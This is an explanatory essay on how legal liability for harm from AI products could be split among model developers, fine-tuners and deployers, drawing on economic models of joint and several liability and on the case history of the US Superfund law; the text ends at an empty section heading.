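# Dividing liability for harm from AI systems built by many firms, and what Superfund's record shows

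## How AI products are built in stages, and the basic rules for sharing liability

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Several firms are often involved in producing and supplying a single AI product. A developer trains a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which other firms build. A modifier changes the model's behaviour for a particular trade, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on the modifier's own data). A deployer provides the finished product to customers or staff. If the product then hurts somebody, a court or a legislature has to decide which of these firms pays, how much, and who bears the shortfall when one of them has no money.

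Pollution law provides the longest test of shared liability. Superfund, a US statute passed in 1980, makes the parties connected with a hazardous-waste site pay for its cleanup, from the owner of the land to the companies whose waste ended up there. Four decades of cleanup bills, lawsuits and studies show how this rule works in practice.

### A patient, a clinic and two suppliers

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a foundation model on its own servers and rents out access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model and receive answers. A software firm, the modifier, pays for access and fine-tunes the model on several thousand conversations between patients and nurses. It sells the result to clinics as a patient assistant that books visits and answers routine questions. One clinic, the deployer, puts the assistant on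 its website. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back, and the assistant answers yes. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the patient spends three weeks in hospital.

Every firm had a part in this. The developer had updated the model a month earlier, and the new version was slightly worse at spotting drug interactions. The modifier had trained the model mostly on cheerful conversations about appointments, which made it less likely to send people to a pharmacist. The clinic had switched on medication questions, against the advice in the modifier's manual, without connecting the assistant to its patients' records.

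AI products can also be built in other ways. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes between systems a firm builds in-house, systems that call another firm's API, and systems a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer. The clinic's assistant combines an API with fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model that customers can fine-tune this way without holding a copy of it.

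The developer holds the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and used to produce every answer. It has the most information about the training data and the model's known failures. It can retrain the model, filter its answers or cut off a customer. It can also test the model on thousands of medical questions, but it cannot test the clinic's assistant because it may not know that the assistant exists.

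The modifier picks the training conversations, writes the standing instructions that the assistant follows, and can test the finished assistant before selling it. But it can test the underlying model only from outside, and when the developer retires a version, the modifier has to move to the next one. Brown warns that some companies selling directly to customers, perhaps small ones, will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk.

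The clinic has its patients' medication lists and can read the transcripts. It also decides which questions the assistant may answer and whether a nurse checks the answers. But it cannot retrain the model, and probably nobody told it how the new version scored on drug interactions. The patient sees only a one-sentence answer on a screen.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same split of knowledge, though they call the modifier the "deployer" and a business like the clinic the "user". They say a warning may never reach the business at the end of the chain because firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or because a firm may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the way the parts interact, so that it shows up only once the product is in use. This last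 kind of risk is hard for any fault rule to handle. In the clinic case, the developer's update might pass every test the developer runs, and the modifier's conversations might look harmless to any reviewer, because the bad answer appears only when the two are combined and someone asks about medication.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) gives a hospital example of the problem. A voice-to-text company updates the model that transcribes doctors' dictation. Accuracy improves overall, but the new version gets a few medical terms wrong for doctors with certain accents. The transcripts go into patient records, which another company's model uses to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The estimates become less accurate, doctors respond less to patients in danger, and several hospitals drop the sepsis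 product. The sepsis company may not know that the voice-to-text company exists, and the voice-to-text company, which may not know that it did any damage, has little reason to check.

Hopkins and colleagues expect such firms to blame one another, with the downstream firm citing the update and the upstream firm citing the way its customer built the model into a product. Their case is hypothetical, so it shows how these disputes could arise but not how often they do. It also shows why evidence is hard to assemble, since the voice-to-text company has the record of what changed, the hospitals have the record of who got worse, and no one firm has both.

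### When anyone can download the model

Suppose instead that the developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, and the modifier downloads them and fine-tunes the model on its own machines. The developer receives no payment, sees no traffic and cannot turn the assistant off. If it later finds the drug-interaction fault, it can publish a corrected version, but the old copies will keep working. In exchange, the modifier can examine the weights directly and keep using the version it tested, without updates it didn't ask for.

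The developer also usually has no contract with the modifier, let alone with the clinic. It can attach a use policy, which lists forbidden or restricted uses, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found such a policy for only 106 (21.2%) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. A policy binds later users only if they agreed to it or had proper notice of it, and US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Many developers also publish under standard open-source licences, which grant such broad rights that a separate use policy may conflict with them. Chae and colleagues add that even a developer that could in principle enforce its policy often has no practical way to find out what later users do.

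Licence terms are often lost as models pass from one developer to the next. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, matched models to the software projects that use them and found that 35.5% of the moves from model to application dropped restrictive licence terms. Licences written specially for AI, which often restrict particular uses, survived in 0.4% of cases. The study used software to read licence files, so it measures missing paperwork, not breaches confirmed by a court. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits, also get shorter from one generation to the next. About a third of the models had no card.

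So a clinic that buys an assistant built on a fine-tuned copy of another fine-tuned model may know less than the clinic in the API example. An injured patient may find that one of the firms in the chain is identified only by a username.

### How long and how concentrated the chains are

Most fine-tuning chains are short. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, traced the ancestors and descendants of the models behind 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. Most chains had at most two rounds of fine-tuning, though the longest had 40. Of the 109,211 models in the collection, 90.1% descended from 161 base models. Laufer and colleagues give a mid-sized example, an IBM model with 146 descendants over five generations. Both studies depend on what uploaders choose to declare, and much of what is on Hugging Face is hobby work.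 Neither would include a commercial chain that runs through a private API, like the clinic's.

The chains look much longer if one counts everything that shaped a model. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) read the technical reports of 15 families of foundation models and recorded every dataset, test, website and other model that went into them. They found 2,778 dependencies, some nine steps away from the finished model. They recorded 681 such items for OLMo 3, an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 38 for OpenAI's GPT-4, a gap that mostly reflects how much each organisation disclosed. The counting is generous, since it includes tests that only scored a model without altering it.

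Even a careful developer can lose track of the models and data its product builds on. OLMo 3's developers avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence, but Hong and colleagues found text rewritten by a Llama model a few steps further up the supply chain. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 was repeating false claims generated by Claude 3, whose output the company had accidentally collected from the web.

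The short fine-tuning chain is more useful to a patient deciding whom to sue, because it covers the few firms that changed the model itself. The wider web matters later, when those firms argue about where the fault began.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped companies instead of models in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, producing a network of 4,520 organisations. The best-connected tenth of companies held about 80% of all ties, and the figure was about 85% for ties involving AI models. The top tenth's share dipped during 2023 but trended upward over the whole period, even as more firms joined the network.

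The map behind these figures tilts towards large model makers, because the search began from 36 of them, and it omits private deals. It also counts relationships, not revenue, and Cen and colleagues think weighting firms by revenue would probably make the industry look even more concentrated. It does not show which firms could pay a large court award. Still, it suggests that a typical chain may well join a very large developer to a modifier with few assets, which is the situation where the rules for sharing liability differ most.

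### Who owes what

Before a court divides a loss, it has to decide whether each firm is liable. Under **negligence**, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The patient would have to show, for instance, that a careful developer would have tested the update on common drug combinations and that this developer did not. Under **strict liability**, a firm pays for harm it caused whether or not it took care. The developer would owe damages for the wrong answer even if its testing had been excellent.

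The standard for AI is unsettled, but for now American courts look more likely to apply negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that under current law judges are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms of reasonable practice are still forming. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that a court need not understand the inside of a self-driving car to infer fault when the car runs a red light, which partly answers the problem of proof. A flat "yes" to taking warfarin with ibuprofen arguably supports the same inference. But the inference doesn't show which of the three firms in the clinic case was at fault.

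Suppose the court finds all three liable and puts the patient's loss at $1 million. It then apportions (divides) the loss, assigning 30% to the developer, 50% to the modifier and 20% to the clinic. The modifier has gone bankrupt and can pay nothing.

Under **joint and several liability**, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one liable party. The patient can demand the full $1 million from the developer, even though the developer's share is $300,000.

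**Contribution** lets a party that has paid seek money from the other liable parties. The developer can recover $200,000 from the clinic, but its $500,000 claim against the modifier is worth nothing.

Under **several-only liability**, each party pays only its own share. The patient collects $300,000 from the developer and $200,000 from the clinic, and bears the other half of the loss.

An **orphan share** is the share of a party that is insolvent, defunct or impossible to find. Here it is the modifier's $500,000.

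| | Joint and several liability | Several-only liability |
|---|---|---|
| Patient receives | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer pays, after contribution | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| Clinic pays | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Modifier pays | $0 | $0 |
| Who bears the orphan share | Developer | Patient |

The joint and several column assumes that the patient collects from the developer. If the patient collected from the clinic instead, the clinic would pay $1 million and recover $300,000 from the developer, leaving it with a $700,000 loss even though its share is only 20%. A court or statute can reduce this imbalance by dividing the orphan share among the solvent parties in proportion to their own shares. The developer would then pay $600,000 and the clinic $400,000.

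The rule for dividing a loss is separate from the standard for liability. A legislature can combine negligence with joint and several liability, or strict liability with several-only, and each combination gives the firms different reasons to spend money on safety beforehand. In the open-weight version of the case, the modifier may be an anonymous uploader whom nobody can trace. Its half of the loss is then an orphan share from the start under any of these combinations, even if the uploader has the money to pay.

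## How the rule for sharing damages changes what each firm spends on safety

A firm that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. When two firms share the damages, each firm's incentive depends on how much it expects to pay and on whether the other can pay at all. An example with two firms shows most of what economists have learned about this since the 1980s.

Suppose an AI product has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. The developer could test its model more thoroughly for $2.5 million, which would cut the chance by 4 percentage points. The deployer could have staff check risky answers for $1 million, which would cut it by another 4 points. Each precaution avoids $4 million of expected harm, so both are worth buying. Together they lower the chance to 2%, and the total cost (precautions plus remaining expected harm) falls from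 $10 million to $5.5 million.

### When both firms can pay

Under strict liability with an equal split, testing saves the developer only half of the $4 million. It would spend $2.5 million to save $2 million, so it does not test. The deployer's precaution also saves it $2 million but costs only $1 million, so the deployer takes it. The chance of harm is then 6%, and the total cost is $7 million. Joint and several liability gives the same result as several-only liability here, because each firm pays $50 million under either rule if harm occurs.

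In this case, both firms would take their precautions if the developer's share were between 62.5% and 75%, because the developer tests if its share is at least 62.5% and the deployer checks answers if its share is at least 25%. But to choose such a split, a court would need to know what the precautions cost and how much harm they prevent, and sometimes no split works. If the deployer's precaution cost $2 million, it would still be worth taking, but the deployer would need a share of at least 50%, and the two minimum shares would add up to 112.5%.

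Negligence avoids this problem because a careful firm owes nothing. Suppose courts treat both precautions as part of reasonable care. If the deployer checks its answers and the developer skips testing, the chance of harm is 6% and only the developer is careless. The developer would bear the whole expected loss of $6 million, so it spends $2.5 million on testing to avoid liability. It would also test if the deployer were careless, because its half of the $10 million expected loss would still be $5 million. The deployer has even more reason to be careful, because its precaution is cheaper. But when both firms are careful, harm still happens 2% of the time, and the victim collects nothing.

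*Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) proved more general versions of these results for firms that can pay in full. (A tortfeasor is someone who commits a civil wrong.) *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), by the same two authors, gives a simpler version of the argument. In its example, two firms dump waste at one landfill, and each extra barrel does more damage than the one before. The victim sues both firms together, nobody settles, and the court divides the damages in proportion to the amount each firm dumped.

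Under strict liability, both firms dump too much. Suppose the damage in thousands of dollars is the square of the total number of barrels, and the firms split it in proportion to the barrels each has dumped. If each has dumped ten, the damage is $400,000 and each pays $200,000. If one firm adds an eleventh barrel, the damage rises by $41,000, but that firm's bill rises by only $31,000. The other firm pays the remaining $10,000.

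Kornhauser and Revesz proved that, under negligence with joint and several liability, the only stable outcome is for both firms to take proper care, provided the court sets the standard of care at the level that is best for society. Under several-only liability, a firm may take too little care, because a careless firm pays only its own share of the damages and the victim absorbs the careful firm's share. In the $100 million example, this would halve the careless developer's expected bill from $6 million to $3 million, making testing barely worthwhile. If courts charged the developer only for the extra risk it created, its expected bill would be $4 million under joint and several liability and $2 million under several-only liability, and in the second case it would stop testing.

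### When the deployer has only $10 million

Now suppose liability is again strict with equal shares, but the deployer has only $10 million in assets. Under several-only liability, the victim collects $50 million from the developer and $10 million from the deployer, and loses the other $40 million. Testing still saves the developer only $2 million, and checking answers saves the deployer just $400,000 because it cannot lose more than $10 million. Neither firm invests, so the chance of harm stays at 10%.

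Under joint and several liability, the victim collects the full $100 million. The developer recovers $10 million from the deployer and is left with a $90 million loss. Testing now cuts the developer's expected loss by $3.6 million, so it invests in testing. The deployer still has only $10 million to lose, so it takes no precaution. The chance of harm falls to 6%, but the deployer's precaution would have cost less than testing.

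Shavell's general model of a single injurer, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), explains the deployer's behaviour. A firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for acts as if the harm were only as large as its assets. Under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and above that level its care rises with its assets. Such a firm also takes on activities it should avoid. The $10 million deployer would launch a product that earned it $2 million and caused $10 million of expected harm, because it would expect to pay only $1 million.

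Shavell also found that a shortage of assets weakens incentives less under negligence than under strict liability, because taking care removes a firm's liability under negligence but only makes a payment less likely under strict liability. In the example, if the developer tests, the deployer will check answers only if it has at least $25 million of assets under strict liability, or about $16.7 million under negligence. A deployer with $10 million is careless under both rules, but the victim is then far worse off under negligence, because the developer has taken care and owes nothing.

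| Rule | Deployer's assets | Developer invests | Deployer invests | Chance of harm | Victim's unpaid loss if harm occurs | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, either sharing rule | Ample | No | Yes | 6% | $0 | $7.0 million |
| Negligence, joint and several | Ample | Yes | Yes | 2% | $100 million | $5.5 million |
| Strict liability, several-only | $10 million | No | No | 10% | $40 million | $10.0 million |
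| Strict liability, joint and several | $10 million | Yes | No | 6% | $0 | $8.5 million |
| Negligence, joint and several | $10 million | Yes | No | 6% | $90 million | $8.5 million |

Insurance is an obvious remedy, but a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it. If the deployer insured its $50 million share, four-fifths of the premium would cover losses it would never have paid. A law could force it to buy full cover. Shavell showed that such a requirement works well if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't do this, a fully insured firm has no reason to take care, and the law may make things worse. He also suggested extending liability to another party that has assets and some control over the firm causing the harm. Joint and several liability extends the deployer's liability to the developer in this way.

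### Why the developer would pay to supervise the deployer

A developer that stands to lose $90 million has a reason to want the deployer to check risky answers, because the checks would cut the developer's expected loss by $3.6 million. The checks cost the deployer $1 million and save it $400,000, so it needs another $600,000 to make them worthwhile. The developer could therefore offer a $700,000 discount to a deployer that agrees to the checks, and spend up to $2.9 million enforcing the agreement without ending up worse off. It could, for instance, audit transcripts or cut off a customer that breaks the agreement. Both precautions would then be in place, and the chance of harm would be 2%.

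Under several-only liability, the developer has the same motive, but it is weaker. The developer pays only $50 million if the harm happens, so the deployer's checks are worth $2 million to it. If the discount and the auditing together cost $2.5 million, the developer would pay for them under joint and several liability but not under several-only liability. Under negligence, a developer that has tested its model gains nothing from supervising anyone, unless courts count supervision as part of reasonable care.

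Faure (2016), in *Attribution of Liability*, credits a 1989 paper by the economist Tom Tietenberg with the idea that joint liability makes firms monitor each other. Faure doubts that this works everywhere. A few companies that share a landfill may be able to monitor each other, but doing so may be too expensive when there are many parties. A developer with thousands of API customers has that problem. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot supervise its users at all, though liability may still lead it to test more before release, or not to publish.

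Faure also warns that a solvent firm may respond to other firms' insolvency by cutting back its activity instead of taking more care. Even with both precautions, the developer would expect to lose $1.8 million on the $10 million deployer (2% of $90 million), and it would turn away a deployer whose business was worth less than that. Turning it away is a good result if the product isn't worth its risk, but a bad one if the product is useful and the deployer can't afford a higher price because most of the benefit goes to patients or other users.

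Prices can also give firms a reason to spend on safety. *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Jacob and Lovat, 2016) models a supplier that sells a safer technology to an industrial operator. Neither can pay for the whole harm alone, but together they can. If the supplier has no competitors, it can raise its price by the full amount that the safer technology saves the operator in liability, so it invests the right amount however the law divides liability between them. In the $100 million example with two solvent firms, testing would save a developer with no competitors $2 million in liability and let it raise its price by up to $2 million. That total of up to $4 million exceeds the $2.5 million cost of testing.

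Competition among suppliers holds the price down and weakens this incentive. The operator takes too little care under any split because it never faces the full harm. Jacob and Lovat therefore put as much liability as possible on the operator when the supplier is a monopolist, and often favour a more even division when the supplier has competitors. This argument is weaker for foundation models because it assumes that buyers can tell how safe the technology is. A clinic that has never seen models' error rates on drug interactions will not pay extra for a more accurate model.

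### When a bigger bill leads to less care

In the example so far, joint and several liability gave the developer more reason to be careful. Kornhauser and Revesz showed in a second paper, *Apportioning Damages among Potentially Insolvent Actors* (1990), that it can also give a firm less reason. They returned to the landfill example, gave one firm no assets, and varied the other's. If the second firm is rich, joint and several liability works better because the firm faces the full cost of the damage. If the second firm has moderate assets, several-only liability can work better. Under the joint rule, its bill is so large that it would lose everything even if it dumped less, so liability gives it no reason to cut back. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect because one firm's insolvency leads the other to act as if it were insolvent too.

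An AI example would need a precaution that limits the size of the harm. Suppose the deployer has no assets and the developer has $60 million. For $1 million, the developer could install monitoring that would cut the harm from $100 million to $70 million without changing its 10% chance. Under several-only liability with equal shares, the monitoring would lower the developer's bill from $50 million to $35 million. That saves $1.5 million on average, so the developer buys it. Under joint and several liability, the developer would owe $70 million with the monitoring and $100 million without it. It would lose its entire $60 million either way, so it doesn't buy the monitoring.

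The effect of the liability rule depends on whether a precaution lowers the chance of harm or the amount. As Jacob and Lovat point out, damage is certain in the 1990 model, and firms affect how much occurs. When a precaution lowers the chance of harm, a bigger bill doesn't weaken the motive to take it. For example, a developer with $60 million would save $2.4 million by testing under joint and several liability and $2 million under several-only. For AI firms, testing before release mostly lowers the chance that a fault gets out, while monitoring afterwards mostly limits how many people it reaches.

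The domino effect also depends on how the two firms' finances are linked. Kornhauser and Revesz note that it cannot occur in a model where one firm's chance of insolvency is independent of the other's. They proved only that neither sharing rule is always better, so a legislature choosing between the two would need to know roughly how much money the firms in the industry have.

### Safety rules aimed only at the downstream firm

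A government can also set a minimum safety standard and penalise firms that miss it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when such a standard applies only to the firm that adapts an AI model for a particular use. The paper's economic model has no victims or courts. Firms in it invest in safety because safer products earn more revenue.

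The two firms first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of safety, *D*, and the downstream firm raises it to a final level, *F*. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and revenue equals *F*. If the developer's share of revenue is *s*, the profits are:

- developer: *sF* − *D*²
- downstream firm: (1 − *s*)*F* − (*F* − *D*)²

Either firm can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

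With revenue split equally and no regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, and earns 0.1875. If the regulator then requires the downstream firm to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the existing level, the developer can stop investing. The downstream firm supplies the whole 0.49 itself because it still makes a small profit of 0.0049. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

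Without the rule, the developer would not have gained by investing nothing. The downstream firm would have added its usual 0.25 and stopped, and the developer would have earned only 0.125. The rule lets the developer rely on the downstream firm to make up the difference.

The drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but a lower standard can reduce safety more. At a standard of 0.38, the developer can still profit by not investing, and the product's safety then falls by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer invests again and the rule has no effect. Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both firms get some of the revenue in a game of this type, some standard below the unregulated level reduces safety, though a standard at or above that level never does. Their calculations suggest that the problem is worse when the developer keeps more of the revenue.

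Safety standards for both firms can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms need regulation to make a promise to invest these amounts binding, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the downstream firm would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised. Laufer and colleagues also simulated a case with three downstream firms in which the firms chose performance as well as safety. A standard for the downstream firms alone made two of the three products less safe, and standards at both levels avoided this.

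Laufer wrote in Fast Company (*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, 2026) that the model does not show whether governments should use liability, audits, taxes or something else. But a lenient negligence standard that courts applied only to deployers would closely resemble the rule that backfires. Strict liability shared between the two firms would differ from that rule because the developer would still pay for part of any harm.

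### What the models leave out

These models mostly assume that everyone knows what each precaution costs and how much it reduces the risk. No AI developer can say that a round of testing will cut the chance of a $100 million accident by exactly 4 percentage points. Courts know less than the developer does, but the good results under negligence depend on courts setting the right standard of care.

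The example also assumes that the effects of the two precautions add up. In practice, one may replace the other, since extra testing is worth less if the deployer's staff already catch nearly every bad answer. Or one may depend on the other, if the staff can't look for a type of error the developer never told them about. Either way, how much one firm should spend depends on what the other has done.

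Another assumption is that the victim always sues and wins. Suppose instead that a victim suffers $100 million in harm and has a 50% chance of winning against each of two solvent, equally responsible firms, with the two outcomes independent. Under several-only liability, the victim's expected recovery is $50 million. Under joint and several liability, it is $75 million, because the victim can collect the full amount by beating either firm. Kornhauser (2013) says in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* that this increase in the value of a claim changes how much care firms take.

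The increase falls unevenly. If one firm is 25% responsible and the other 75%, their expected payments under the joint rule are $31.25 million and $43.75 million. Kornhauser and Revesz argue that whether the extra liability is fair depends on why the victim's chances are only 50%. If the firms are responsible but this is hard to prove, joint and several liability brings their payments closer to the harm they did. It makes them pay too much if their responsibility is truly in doubt.

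The models of care also leave out settlement, which has its own theory. *Incentives to Settle Under Joint and Several Liability* (Chang and Sigman 1999) tested that theory on Superfund cases. The models don't account for a firm that avoids studying a risk because the results could be used against it in court, and they cannot show whether real firms respond to liability as the arithmetic predicts.

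Finally, Kornhauser and Revesz treat each firm's assets as fixed. In practice, a developer facing a $90 million loss could move the product into a subsidiary with only $10 million in assets. Unless courts let victims collect from the parent company, testing would then save the subsidiary only $400,000. Neither firm would invest in safety, so the chance of harm would return to 10%.

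## Superfund's rules for who pays and how the bill is split

Congress passed Superfund in December 1980, after the discovery of heavily contaminated sites such as Love Canal in New York. Its formal name is the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers it. The law is notoriously poorly drafted. According to Nagle's *CERCLA's Mistakes*, the usual explanation is that a lame-duck Congress hurried the bill through before Ronald Reagan and a Republican Senate took office. Because of the poor drafting, federal judges had to work out several of the main liability rules.

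### Who is liable, and for what

When the government sued over the cost of clearing the Bluff Road waste site near Columbia, South Carolina, it named eight defendants. As Judge Simons (1986), in *United States v. South Carolina Recycling and Disposal, Inc*, listed them, they were four companies that had generated waste, the two owners of the land, a tenant and the site's operator. The liability section of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* covers four classes of people and companies:

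- the current owner and operator of a site
- anyone who owned or operated it at the time of the disposal
- anyone who arranged for the disposal or treatment of hazardous substances that they owned or possessed, such as a factory that paid a landfill to take its drums (an "arranger")
- anyone who transported the substances to a site that they had chosen

Anyone who may fall into one of these classes is a potentially responsible party (PRP). In United States v. Bestfoods (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company is itself an operator of its subsidiary's plant only if it ran the plant's operations related to pollution.

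Liable parties owe the government's cleanup costs, other people's necessary cleanup costs, the cost of health studies, and damages for harm to natural resources such as fisheries. At an ordinary site, the Act generally caps these damages at $50 million but does not cap cleanup costs. The Act does not compensate people made ill by the waste, who have to sue under other laws.

Liability is strict, and according to EPA's *Superfund Liability*, following industry standards does not excuse a company. EPA says the government needs to show only that waste of the same type as the defendant's was at a site with an actual or threatened release. It does not have to trace particular barrels. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in 1993 that when contamination has several sources, nobody has to prove a specific link between the cleanup costs and one generator's waste. Arguments about who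 caused what therefore come up mostly later, when defendants try to divide the bill.

The few original defences require a defendant to prove that the sole cause of the release was an act of God, an act of war, or the conduct of a third party. A defendant that blames a third party must also show that it handled the substance with due care and took precautions against what that party might foreseeably do. The third-party defence fails if the third party's conduct was connected to a contract with the defendant. A factory that paid a landfill to take its drums therefore cannot escape liability by blaming the landfill for letting them leak.

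Congress has since exempted several groups, partly because the threat of liability was discouraging useful work. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act*, reports that contractors were wary of cleaning up sites and that banks feared foreclosing on contaminated land. Congress limited contractors' liability in 1986 and lenders' in 1996, and exempted many scrap recyclers in 1999. In 2002 it gave relief to companies that had sent only tiny amounts of waste, to owners whose land had been polluted from a neighboring property, and to buyers who investigate a property before buying it.

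### Ordering a cleanup or suing for its cost

EPA can make liable parties clean up a site, or it can do the work itself and sue them for the cost. It can order a cleanup when a release may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. A company that refuses without sufficient cause faces fines of up to $25,000 a day under the U.S. Code, an amount since raised for inflation. If the government then has to pay for the cleanup, the company may also owe punitive damages of up to three times the cost.

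A company usually cannot ask a court to review the order before deciding whether to obey. It must either refuse and wait for the government to sue, or finish the work and seek reimbursement, which requires proving that it was not liable or that the cleanup EPA chose was arbitrary or unlawful. General Electric argued that this system violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the argument in 2010, because a company that refuses an order can have a full court hearing before it pays any fine.

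If EPA does the work itself, it can draw on a trust fund and then sue to recover the cost. The court reviews EPA's choice of cleanup only on the agency's own record, and under the U.S. Code it must uphold that choice unless it was arbitrary or unlawful. A judgment on liability also binds the defendant in later suits over further costs at the same site, so a company can be held liable years before anyone knows the final cost.

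### How judges supplied joint and several liability

The 1980 Act does not contain the words "joint and several". It takes its standard of liability from a section of the Clean Water Act that courts had already interpreted as imposing strict liability. The House bill had provisions on joint and several liability, but *Nonparties' Responsibility Under CERCLA*, a 1992 article, notes that senators removed them in last-minute changes. Companies argued that by removing them, Congress had rejected joint and several liability.

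The leading decision is United States v. Chem-Dyne (1983). Chem-Dyne's owners had let thousands of drums and tanks of waste pile up at a site in Hamilton, Ohio. In 1982, more than 100 companies settled with the federal and state governments over removing the drums and tanks. The government sued 24 others, which asked for an early ruling that they were not jointly and severally liable.

Judge Carl Rubin refused. In his view, Congress had deleted the language because it did not want to impose joint and several liability in every case, and had left the question to the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. He took his rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. Under that rule, a defendant pays only for the part of the harm it caused if it can prove that there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Otherwise, it is liable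 for all of it.

The burden of proof matters a lot when records are decades old. Suppose three companies each sent 1,000 drums to a landfill and nobody knows whose drums leaked. If the government had to prove each company's share, it might recover nothing. Under Rubin's rule, it can recover the full cost from any of the three.

Weighing each company's waste was not enough to divide the harm at Chem-Dyne. The site held about 608,000 pounds of material from 289 generators and transporters, and some of it had mixed. Rubin pointed out that a small amount of one chemical may be more toxic, or spread further through groundwater, than a large amount of another. The harm in the Fifth Circuit's 1993 case was easier to divide because the contamination was a single substance, chromium, from companies that had run the same metal-plating shop one after another. The court found a reasonable basis for division.

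A federal court in Pennsylvania soon followed Rubin in *United States v. Wade*, holding that a uniform national rule should govern because the federal interest in hazardous waste was so strong. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* in 2009, the federal appeals courts had fully adopted Rubin's approach.

### Liability for waste dumped before 1980

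Superfund also applies to companies that finished dumping before it became law on December 11, 1980, even if the dumping was legal at the time. The Act does not state this outright, but its wording suggests it. The Act uses the past tense for those it covers, such as anyone who "owned", "operated" or "arranged". It also excludes liability for damage to natural resources if both the release and the damage occurred wholly before the law passed, an exception that would be unnecessary if the Act didn't otherwise apply to earlier conduct.

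Companies argued that Superfund's retroactive liability violated due process, which protects against arbitrary or irrational laws. The Eighth Circuit rejected the argument in 1986 in a case about a Missouri chemical maker whose drums had been put in a trench on a farm in 1971. It relied on a 1976 Supreme Court decision that let Congress charge coal companies for the lung disease of miners who had already left the industry. Under that decision, a retroactive economic law needs a legitimate purpose and a rational way of pursuing it. The Eighth Circuit held that cleaning up old sites was a legitimate purpose and that charging those who had created and profited from the sites was a rational way to pursue it.

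In the Bluff Road case, the Fourth Circuit added in 1988 that the companies had benefited from cheap disposal and, even if their methods were legal, could have foreseen that careless disposal might do enormous damage. This reasoning is more persuasive for a company that paid a suspiciously low price than for one that used the best-run landfill in its area, but strict liability applies equally to both.

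In 1996, a federal judge in Alabama disagreed with other courts and held that Congress had not made it clear enough that Superfund was meant to cover past conduct. The Eleventh Circuit reversed the ruling the next year.

A more serious threat came from Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel (1998). Eastern had left direct coal mining in the 1960s, but a 1992 law made it pay for the health care of retired miners who had once worked for it. The Supreme Court struck down the law as applied to Eastern by five votes to four, but the majority did not agree on a reason. Four justices thought the law took Eastern's property without compensation. They stressed that it imposed a liability that the company could not have anticipated and that was out of proportion to its past conduct. Justice Anthony Kennedy rejected that theory and found a due process violation instead. The four dissenters agreed with Kennedy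 that due process was the right test but thought the law passed it.

Superfund defendants relied on *Eastern*, but the Sixth and Eighth Circuits rejected their arguments in 2001, and the Second Circuit did so in 2003. No single line of reasoning in *Eastern* had a majority, so the decision offered little guidance beyond its own facts. Those facts also differed from a typical Superfund case. The company in *Eastern* had to fund benefits that the industry promised after the company had left, while a Superfund defendant pays to clean up contamination to which it has a direct connection. The distinction is weaker when a company that sent a few drums to a site where the harm can't be divided has to pay to clean up everyone's waste, although it can sue the others for their shares.

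Retroactive liability also matters for substances that the government adds to Superfund's list long after 1980. In 2024, EPA designated two PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, as hazardous substances. In testimony on PFAS, the Congressional Research Service explained that a designation does not by itself make anyone liable. But a company that released the chemicals decades ago may be liable if the other conditions for liability are met.

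### How a court arrived at 9%

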